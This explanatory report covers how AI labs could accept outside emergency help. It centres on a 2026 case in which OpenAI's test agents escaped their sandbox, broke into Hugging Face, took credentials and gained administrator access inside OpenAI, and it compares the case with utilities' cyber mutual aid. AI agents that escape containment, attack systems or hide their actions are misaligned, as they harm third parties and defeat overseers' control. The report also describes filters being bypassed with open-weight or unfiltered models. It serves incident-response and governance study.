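# Accepting Outside Emergency Help During a Serious AI Incident

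## What is outside help, and why might a lab need it?

Outside help in a serious AI incident is assistance from people whom the organisation in charge neither employs nor commands. A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, large harm, and which needs a response within hours or days. The organisation in charge may be a government, but more often it will be a lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models. The requester is the organisation that faces the incident and asks for help or is offered it. A helper is any outside party that gives help, such as a rival lab, a contractor, an independent expert or a government agency.

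Electricity companies have standing arrangements to lend one another repair crews after storms. This is called mutual aid, an arrangement made before any emergency that lets members ask one another for help on agreed terms. AI labs have so far set up shared arrangements mainly for exchanging information.

### How an incident can begin

In cases of misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, as when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

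In a malfunction, a system does the wrong thing without any intent to harm. RAND, an American policy research organisation, gives the example of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) wiping companies' codebases. Losing one codebase would disrupt a single firm, but the same fault in an agent that thousands of firms run would be a serious incident.

Loss of control means that an AI system is acting outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI reportedly did not notice until after the FBI had heard about it (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

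Researchers do not agree on where loss of control starts. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes a narrower definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A lab that uses this narrower definition will call for help late, when control is already very hard to recover.

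### What helpers could bring

A lab knows its own model best and can switch off its own servers, but much of what it needs in an emergency is outside the lab. The damage may be on another company's machines, and the person misusing the model may have accounts with several other labs. The lab cannot compel a hosting company to hand over its logs. Its security team may cope well in an ordinary week but be far too small to read several days of records in one night.

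| Helper | What it could bring | What makes it awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Warnings about accounts or flaws that both labs share; spare computing power; access to its model | It competes with the requester and may see trade secrets |
| Security contractor | Forensic staff who trace what an intruder did on a network | It may know little about how AI models behave |
| Independent AI evaluator | People who test models for dangerous behaviour; a credible outside opinion | It has no power to order anyone to do anything |
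| Home government | Legal powers over companies and suspects; intelligence; police | The agency that helps may share what it learns with one that punishes |
| Foreign agency | Powers over servers and companies on its own territory; its own technical staff | The requester's government may object |

A lab that no longer trusts its own model may want another one to sift the evidence. A rival can open an account for the lab, which keeps the rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, on the rival's own machines. Handing over the weights would be a much larger favour, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The lab can avoid asking for either favour by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

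The Frontier Model Forum is the labs' own industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists outside lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies among the parties that may support a lab. The list does not include rival labs, although the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are themselves rivals.

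### Reporting, sharing and investigating are different jobs

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident response from information sharing and incident reporting, although people often use "incident response" for anything that happens between companies and governments when AI goes wrong. Information sharing is ongoing, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the event meets a legal threshold. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering. Emergency help is the part of incident response that outsiders do.

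Investigation comes after emergency help and has a different aim. An investigator wants to know what happened and perhaps who was at fault, so the evidence needs to be left alone. Helpers are there to stop the harm, which can mean wiping a machine the investigator wants to examine. The same contractor may do both jobs in turn, but a lab that treats them as one job may withhold information from a helper for fear that an investigator will use it against the lab.

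In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A recipient may use what it learns to improve its incident response plans. That preparation is useful, but it falls far short of sending engineers to help a rival during an emergency. The Forum also cautions that requiring companies to report incidents does not in itself create the capacity to respond to them. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so its wariness of broad reporting duties is partly self-interest, but it is clearly right on this point, because an agency can receive a perfect report and have nobody to send.

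### From the first alarm to the last password

Suppose a lab discovers that one of its agents has been logging in to other companies' servers with stolen passwords. Staff may take longer to recognise that they can't deal with the incident alone than they took to discover it, because a team that believes it has nearly solved a problem is badly placed to judge that it needs help.

The lab may then ask for help, or someone may offer it first. A rival that has spotted the same stolen passwords could call before the lab knows it has an emergency. Either way, somebody with authority must accept, and that person will want to know what the helper will see, who bears the risk and whether competition law permits the contact. Lawyers can settle these questions in a week, but settling them in an hour is much harder.

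After accepting outside help, a lab must check identities, open accounts, sign confidentiality terms and decide which systems to keep closed to the helper, above all the model weights. An embedded assessor is an outside expert who has standing access inside a lab on terms agreed in advance. The assessor has already gone through these steps and could start at once if those terms allow emergency work.

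Helpers also need to know whose orders to follow. Direction and control is the authority to tell helpers what to do while they work on the incident. A contractor will expect the lab to have this authority, but a government agency may expect to take charge itself. If nobody has settled who is in charge, one team may shut down a server that another is watching to trace the intruder. Because helpers know they can do damage even under good direction, some emergency laws include responder immunity, which shields them, with exceptions, from legal liability for harm they do while giving emergency help.

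Someone must also pay for the help. A contractor charges fees, a public agency may charge nothing, and a rival lab might want its costs back or a favour in return. Finally, the lab must end the helper's access. It closes the accounts, recovers or deletes copies of its records, and agrees with the helper on what the helper may publish or reuse. A rival's engineer will remember what she saw, so terms on later use matter more for a rival than for most other helpers. The Frontier Model Forum advises labs to write response playbooks, test their escalation procedures and form relationships with outside parties beforehand. Its brief does not cover payment or ending access.

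### Who responds to loss of control

Familiar responders already handle misuse and malfunction. For example, a hacked hospital can call the police and a security firm. There is no comparable list of responders for loss of control, though researchers have begun to draft one.

Somani and colleagues found that labs' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, train with them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should agree on a definition with developers, consider making reports of risks and incidents mandatory, and protect employees who raise the alarm. Developers, government departments and AI safety institutes (the state bodies that test advanced models) should improve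 coordination across sectors and borders. The missing threshold is the finding most relevant to outside help, because without one each lab decides for itself when an incident has become an emergency, and each has reasons to decide late.

Gruetzemacher instead sorts incidents by how drastic the response must be. In Class 0, the disruption stays within a single data centre, and the developer can stop the incident without outside help. Class 1 requires restrictions on networks, computing clusters or other important infrastructure, which only national authorities could impose, often with several governments acting together. Class 2 requires a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure. The shutdown would itself do enormous harm, so Gruetzemacher reserves the decision for the highest political authority, after very firm confirmation of the threat.

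This scheme goes straight from the developer to the state, with no assigned role for rival labs, contractors or evaluators, though they could help most while an incident is still small. Gruetzemacher also expects escalation beyond one data centre to be abrupt, because an incident that outgrows a single facility probably involves many copies of a system or many agents acting together. If so, a lab would have little time between managing alone and needing a government, and it would have to ask for help while the incident still looked manageable.

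The claim that a developer can handle Class 0 alone is true of stopping the model, but of little else. In Gruetzemacher's own example, an agent spreads malicious software from a data centre before its developer detects and terminates it. The companies with infected machines still need help afterwards, some of which only the developer can give.

Neither framework settles how to manage incidents that cross borders. Gruetzemacher lists this among the paper's most significant limitations, because no single nation could manage a major cross-border incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends starting with compatible incident classifications and emergency procedures, which countries could adopt while keeping their own systems of governance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would have bodies such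 as the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute coordinate the response, and would assign responsibility for it before an incident occurs. Governments may not be ready for this role. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted incident response among the capacities that the US federal government still had to build (CNAS, 2025).

### Why labs may prepare too little

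Labs publish policies on how they will keep dangerous capabilities in check. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what several organisations would have to do together if prevention failed. They contain triggers, such as a test result at which a lab must strengthen its safeguards or withhold a model. These triggers govern the lab's own conduct, and they give a rival, a cloud provider or a regulator little idea of what the lab would do in a crisis or need from them. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a lab's systems and then fails to improve itself, so that nobody can tell how dangerous it is. The organisations involved might first discuss such a case while it was happening.

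Mengesha's explanation is economic. Preparedness protects many people, most of whom pay nothing for it, while the cost falls on the company that slows its development, narrows a product's release or keeps staff on standby. Each company therefore does better if the others prepare. Vagueness also has commercial value, because a company that has not said what it will do keeps its bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, and Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which joint investment collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

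As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file plans stating what steps they would take and what resources they would commit in a set of scenarios. An authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Mengesha concedes that some would file plans they could not or would not carry out. Even an honest plan might cover only what a company would do for itself, so a registry meant to support outside help would need to record what each company would lend to others.

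The argument rests on theory and on parallels with nuclear safety, pandemics and infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) partly tests it by scoring twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, including one on escalation and incident response. On that one, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10% or less, much as Mengesha would predict. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, and Nvidia scored 75%, chiefly for committing to regular safety drills.

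Nvidia would keep an unusually large share of the benefit from a quick recovery, because it sells chips to much of the industry and an incident that closed data centres would hurt its sales whoever had caused it. Microsoft and Google have a similar stake through their large cloud businesses, yet their AI frameworks score near the bottom. They may keep their response plans in their ordinary security departments, where this study did not look. The scores also measure what companies wrote down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, so a promise to hold drills is only weak evidence that a company holds them.

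Mengesha's argument is strongest for preparations whose benefits a company cannot keep to itself, such as a common vocabulary for incidents or spare engineers for another company's emergency. It is weaker for a lab's own drills and for a contract with a forensic firm. Those benefit any lab whose business customers would leave after a long outage, and especially the labs with the most capable models, which are the most likely to need them. Mutual aid lies in between, since a group can refuse to help companies that contribute nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that rivals will join such a group when the contribution is information, and the Forum reports that the first year brought concrete security improvements. Lending engineers and computing power costs much more than sharing information.

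Fear of the public may also motivate labs to help each other. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were planning for the reaction to a catastrophe. A revolt against the whole industry would hurt careful labs along with the careless one, so each has a reason to help a rival contain its emergency, but also to hope that another lab will send the people. Planning for public anger is also different from planning a rescue. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are preparing a joint standards body without government oversight. Such a body could, with modest effort, write the common vocabulary that Mengesha finds missing, but keeping a team ready to work inside a competitor's systems would require far more from its members.

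## Who helped after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

Neither company had such a team to call on in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and both had to find help as they went along. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. During the test, the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's servers while looking for ways to pass. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 AI agents joined the attack. The agents took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

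### When each company knew

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research network. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service. It takes the service offline, adds protections and restarts its tests. |
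| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the two investigations. |
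| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
| 29 July | Outside researchers begin work at OpenAI. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports. |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had heard about the breach. Both accounts can be true. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own tool raised the alarm, but only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after it had told the public. The alarm concerned OpenAI's own network, and staff needed another day to connect it with Hugging Face.

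OpenAI had missed earlier chances. An internal team had seen agents behaving in related ways in late May, but OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not understand how much this mattered. They believed they had fixed the problem, so they had no reason to call for outside help, and the tests resumed two days later.

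### Help that stopped the attack

Hugging Face's own staff and software stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's system for sifting security alerts, which uses a language model, flagged the break-in. Staff closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder from the affected servers, rebuilt those servers and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI later confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies' teams made contact.

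The main intrusion ran from a Saturday to a Monday, so there was hardly time for anyone else to help. As one of its fixes, Hugging Face made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Agents kept attacking OpenAI's research network after Hugging Face shut them out, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of research servers. The most useful outside help OpenAI received at this stage was information from Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

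OpenAI and Hugging Face had already been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI, as a customer, asked a sensible question about its own data but not about the attacker. If the companies had compared technical records on 17 July, OpenAI might have found its agents before they gained administrator access on 19 July. This is speculation, because Hugging Face may not have spotted the OpenAI server name by then. Still, comparing records would have taken very little effort, perhaps one phone call between two security teams with permission to share what they had.

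OpenAI's staff then carried out the containment themselves. They stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised servers. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work on the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found another version still running. Since OpenAI had trouble finding every running copy of its own model, it would probably have struggled to tell an outsider where to look.

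JFrog, a software company, helped to prevent further harm. OpenAI ran one of JFrog's products in its research network, and the agents had found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July and others after the breach, and the two companies reproduced the problems and checked the repairs together. This protected other companies that used the product, though it could not help Hugging Face's servers. JFrog and OpenAI did not have to invent terms for working together because they followed an established practice in computer security, in which anyone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately before publishing it.

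### The requests that commercial models blocked

After finding the intruder, Hugging Face had to read more than 17,000 recorded events to learn what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. This was also part of stopping the attack, because responders needed to know which credentials to replace. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models running on the providers' machines, but the providers' safety filters blocked the logs, which were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

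Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With the model, the company finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in that data, on the company's systems.

The commercial providers' refusal to help Hugging Face came from an automatic filter applying rules they had set in advance for everyone. No person decided to refuse a customer in the middle of an emergency. Hugging Face did not name the providers, so the episode can't be held against any one lab. Z.ai helped without knowing it, because it had already published the model's weights and Hugging Face could use them without asking permission, signing anything or waiting for an answer. Published weights are equally useful to attackers, and Hugging Face wrote at the time that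 the intruder might itself be running on an unrestricted open-weight model.

The software developer Simon Willison saw the incident as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. It shows that a filter can obstruct the people it is meant to protect. It is less clear how much damage the block did, because Hugging Face had capable hardware and staff who knew how to use it, and still finished the analysis within hours. A hospital or a small software firm could have been unable to do the same. One reader asked about this under the disclosure, and another replied that four desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2, though most small firms don't have that much hardware ready.

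Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers who later worked at OpenAI, ran into the same obstacle. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the agents' records, and OpenAI's cyber filters at first got in their way. OpenAI then gave them a version without the filters, which they called crucial for their work. The researchers were in the same building as people who could lift the restriction, whereas Hugging Face had found no way around the providers' filters during its own analysis.

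By 21 July, after the break-in, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. Hugging Face might have avoided the lockout if the providers it tried had given it similar approval a week earlier. The company concluded that defenders should test a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models and was sharing its experience with the providers.

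### Money, tools and a new alliance

The two companies were publicly friendly. In OpenAI's statement of 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and called for AI safety work to happen in the open. By 25 July, he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the hack's details to be released so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

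The request for computing power is closer to compensation than to emergency help, since Hugging Face had already removed the intruder. In its 28 July update, OpenAI mentioned the trusted access programme and a contribution to Hugging Face's own review of the incident, but no computing power. OpenAI partly met the second request in August with its technical report, which describes the attack in considerable detail.

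On 27 July, NVIDIA and more than 35 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open tools and models for AI security. NVIDIA said in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that the group would use open technology to fix and disclose software flaws. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Palantir joined, but StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. The launch came six days after OpenAI's disclosure, but preparations for a group of that size had probably begun earlier.

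The alliance's purpose fits what had just happened to Hugging Face, because defenders who can inspect a model and run it themselves do not depend on a provider's filter. But the members promised tools, which do not come with experts available to use them at any hour. On 4 August, participants in the alliance also proposed a plan for organisations to learn from one another's AI security incidents in confidence, in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The plan was a draft for public comment and concerned lessons from past incidents. The absence of the three labs matters more for this plan than for the tools, because they run the most capable models and would have some of the most useful incidents to report.

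### Help that explained the attack

Several other helpers arrived after the intruder was gone, or worked mainly on establishing what had happened. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name, to investigate the incident and review its security policies, and they were still working on 16 July.

OpenAI's best-known contractor was CrowdStrike, a large American cybersecurity company. It worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an expert's findings confidential in later lawsuits. OpenAI wrote that CrowdStrike had been involved since the early days of the response. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and helped identify improvements. OpenAI called it a key partner in the response, so it may have helped with containment too, but the specific tasks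 OpenAI described were mostly verification. CrowdStrike had also taken a public position on open security tools by joining the Open Secure AI Alliance as an inaugural partner (CrowdStrike, 2026), but OpenAI had not joined.

Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. The FBI was very probably one of them, judging by the Reuters account that Axios relayed. A local police force may also have received a report, but the evidence for that is weaker. Neither company credited law enforcement with helping to contain the attack when it described its response.

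Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to the police, and the attacker turned out to be OpenAI, which it was now working with. Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Several attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, also took an interest. A victim that calls the police for help may be unable to stop the investigation that follows, and the next lab whose model escapes will know this when it decides how quickly to admit it.

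### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In late July it urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work, The Decoder reported. On 29 July METR reached an agreement with OpenAI.

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no fee. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. The original plan was for two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, which made six days in all.

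The return visits gave the researchers much more evidence. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and their second draft pointed out that the collection was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a much larger, overlapping set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Over the three visits, it also increased tenfold the speed at which they could run its models. The researchers revised their report heavily each time. If they had stopped after the agreed two days, they would have published a less complete account and might not have known how much was missing.

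OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

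The first six questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover other topics, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

The researchers also could not question the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and had closed it to its own researchers as well. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it made the attack harder to explain. The researchers had to rely on records and on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

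Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than they could read. They handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The team found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They saw no specific case of lying but doubted they would have caught one. They judged, fairly, that three people could not have covered this material by hand in six days. A larger team with more time would have depended less on the model.

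OpenAI had the right to remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. In return, the researchers could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe, so readers could at least tell whether the cuts were minor or had removed much of the substance. The researchers reported no such removal beyond what they had marked in the text.

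### How independent was the inquiry?

METR needs good working relationships with AI companies and wants them to share bad news voluntarily. Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report on OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

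METR had refused a fee, but it was still under pressure because it could enter a lab only by invitation. If OpenAI disliked the report, it and every other lab watching could decline to invite METR in the future. An investigator in this position can get all the facts right and still soften a heading or leave out an unflattering comparison. Readers cannot measure the effect, and they know about it only because the researchers chose to tell them.

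Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only people known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", Common Dreams reported. They called for a federal body with power to investigate. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, accusing it of taking steps to limit independent accountability. He asked whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood and requested a list of all incidents in which its agents had escaped containment.

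The critics' best evidence is the period that the inquiry covered. OpenAI ended it at 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, which makes sense for an inquiry into Hugging Face. But this excluded the following six days, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network, as well as the related behaviour in May. An inquiry into how close OpenAI had come to losing control of its research systems would have started with the days that were left out.

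Wijk and colleagues took a more favourable view, calling the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. They gained access while OpenAI's own investigation was still running, and its staff answered their questions and gathered new data during an extremely busy period. Until then, when a lab's models misbehaved, the public mostly had to rely on the lab's own account. The researchers' conclusions also went into OpenAI's report, so the inquiry had some effect on the company's thinking as well as its reputation.

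The critics and METR are partly judging different things. Letting outsiders in within ten days of the 19 July alert is a good precedent, and the larger set of transcripts shows that their presence improved the evidence. But it is a bad precedent for the company under investigation to choose the dates, approve the questions and edit the result. OpenAI still described the investigation as independent when it published its own report, though that description fits the researchers' analysis much better than the terms they worked under.

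### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The breach also prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, the contractor that had built the test environments, worked with Anthropic on the review. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything until it told them, whereas Hugging Face had found the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

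On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it was talking to METR about an outside review. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning the review, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR.

| | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
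|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind most of the attack | Access to the relevant models was part of the talks in July |
| Staff | Nine researchers answered questions | Employees may share confidential information |

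On paper, these terms are much better than OpenAI's. Eight weeks would let investigators read far more for themselves, and access to transcripts from other dates would let them look for a pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but any extension needs Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could also be patient, because its incidents had ended before it found them and METR was coming to explain them rather than to stop an attack in progress.

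In August, before METR's inquiry was under way, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts to hand over to METR when they found a set that their first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. METR is to examine the January incident along with the other three.

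## Can rival labs help one another as electric utilities do?

OpenAI and Hugging Face named several helpers after the July 2026 break-in, but none was a rival lab. Since 2016, American electricity companies have had a programme, Cyber Mutual Assistance, for lending one another computer security experts. It is a useful model for labs because a company that accepts this help in an emergency has to let people from its own industry see things it normally keeps secret.

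The programme belongs to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group led by utility chief executives that represents the industry in dealings with the federal government. In slides for an exercise, Batz listed two events that preceded the programme: a large grid security exercise in November 2015 and the cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity companies a month later. Utilities already had regional groups for storm damage, with legal and financial rules for sharing, but a utility with infected computers needed a different kind of help. *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi and colleagues, 2018) noted that the regional groups lent only routine things such as bucket trucks, line crews, poles and wires.

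### How a utility joins and asks for help

Any organisation that provides electricity, or materially supports its provision, can join the Cyber Mutual Assistance programme free of charge by signing a confidentiality agreement and appointing a coordinator. The American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities, encourages them to do this in calm times in its guide *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?*. New members receive playbooks and security tools, and they can attend briefings on new threats. Members also meet in person twice a year for training and exercises, according to the association.

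The coordinator is the most important part of the design. *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, the council's 2017 leaflet, calls for a senior employee who can act for the company and who has, or manages people who have, enough technical skill to judge a wide range of requests. Each member therefore has one person who knows what the company can spare and has the authority to offer it.

Labs could use such a coordinator. Two coordinators might have compared evidence about the Hugging Face attack during the companies' first call if one of them had thought to ask.

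They would also have needed permission to share it. Utilities get this from the council's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (2016), which every member signs in advance. It covers everything a member discloses while asking for or giving help, any analysis a helper writes, and anything a helper overhears or sees on a computer screen. Members may use this information only for the programme, unless the company that supplied it consents in writing to another use.

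The agreement makes an exception that lets a member use the information, and share it internally, to respond to an actual or threatened cyber emergency that puts its own systems at risk. An engineer who finds malicious software on another member's network can therefore search for it on her own company's network.

A member may disclose confidential information if a court or government agency demands it. The member must notify the others in writing within five business days of receiving the demand, and may comply seven business days after notifying them. This gives the affected company time to object. Publicly owned utilities may also receive requests under open-records laws, and can then release only the information that, in their lawyers' written opinion, the law requires them to release.

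A member can leave on ten days' notice. It must then return or destroy what it received, and its duty of confidentiality lasts another ten years. The agreement does not cover payment, liability for a helper's mistakes, or direction and control, so members must settle those matters elsewhere.

In an emergency, the coordinator can call one counterpart directly or ask several or all of them for help. Any member may decline. Those that accept can provide advice, staff or equipment, but the council intends the help to be advisory and short-term. Presumably, a visiting expert who read the logs could recommend shutting down a server, but the utility's own staff would decide whether to do it. Afterwards, the utility repays the helpers' relevant costs. Members can also ask for help strengthening their defences before anything has gone wrong.

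### Is there evidence that it works?

In April 2026 the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council reported that the programme had more than 190 participating organisations, which together serve over 85% of US electricity and natural gas customers. Small utilities can join on the same terms as large ones. *Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, an advisory for customer-owned electric cooperatives, states that cooperatives of any size are eligible.

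There is little public evidence of how the programme performs in an emergency. In the same overview, the council described its pandemic task force in detail, including its 300 volunteers and the ten editions of its guide. For Cyber Mutual Assistance, it gave the membership but no number of requests and no example of a utility that received help. The American Public Power Association's guide, which marks ten years of the programme, gives no example either.

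This silence has an innocent explanation, because the confidentiality agreement also covers requests for help. A utility that has been rescued may not want its customers or regulators to know, and its helpers cannot tell them without permission. But labs that want to copy the arrangement have only its well-drafted agreements and wide membership to go on, with no public record of how often members agree to help, how fast they arrive or whether they make a difference.

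### Problems that the planners foresaw

Three months before the first utilities signed the agreement, the Army Cyber Institute held a workshop at West Point on how such help might work. Utilities, grid operators, the US military's cyber command and the bank Citigroup sent people. An industry working group already planning the programme gave a presentation.

The participants worried about who would be in charge. They were unsure who would lead the response if hackers attacked a private company that supplied power to a military base, and whether the base would get its power back before other customers. They also asked who would direct intelligence work and speak to the public. None of these questions has a technical answer, and all of them would arise if a lab had to bring in a rival's engineers and FBI agents on the same night.

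Monken and colleagues also printed the participants' unedited notes, which are individual worries rather than findings. One participant asked, "What gives one the right to be in an information system?" Another wanted some assurance that military helpers would not do more harm on a network than the utility's own team. A third predicted that company lawyers would want helpers to protect any data they captured or, preferably, destroy it. Other notes covered competition law, indemnities (promises to cover someone else's legal losses) and who would pay the helpers.

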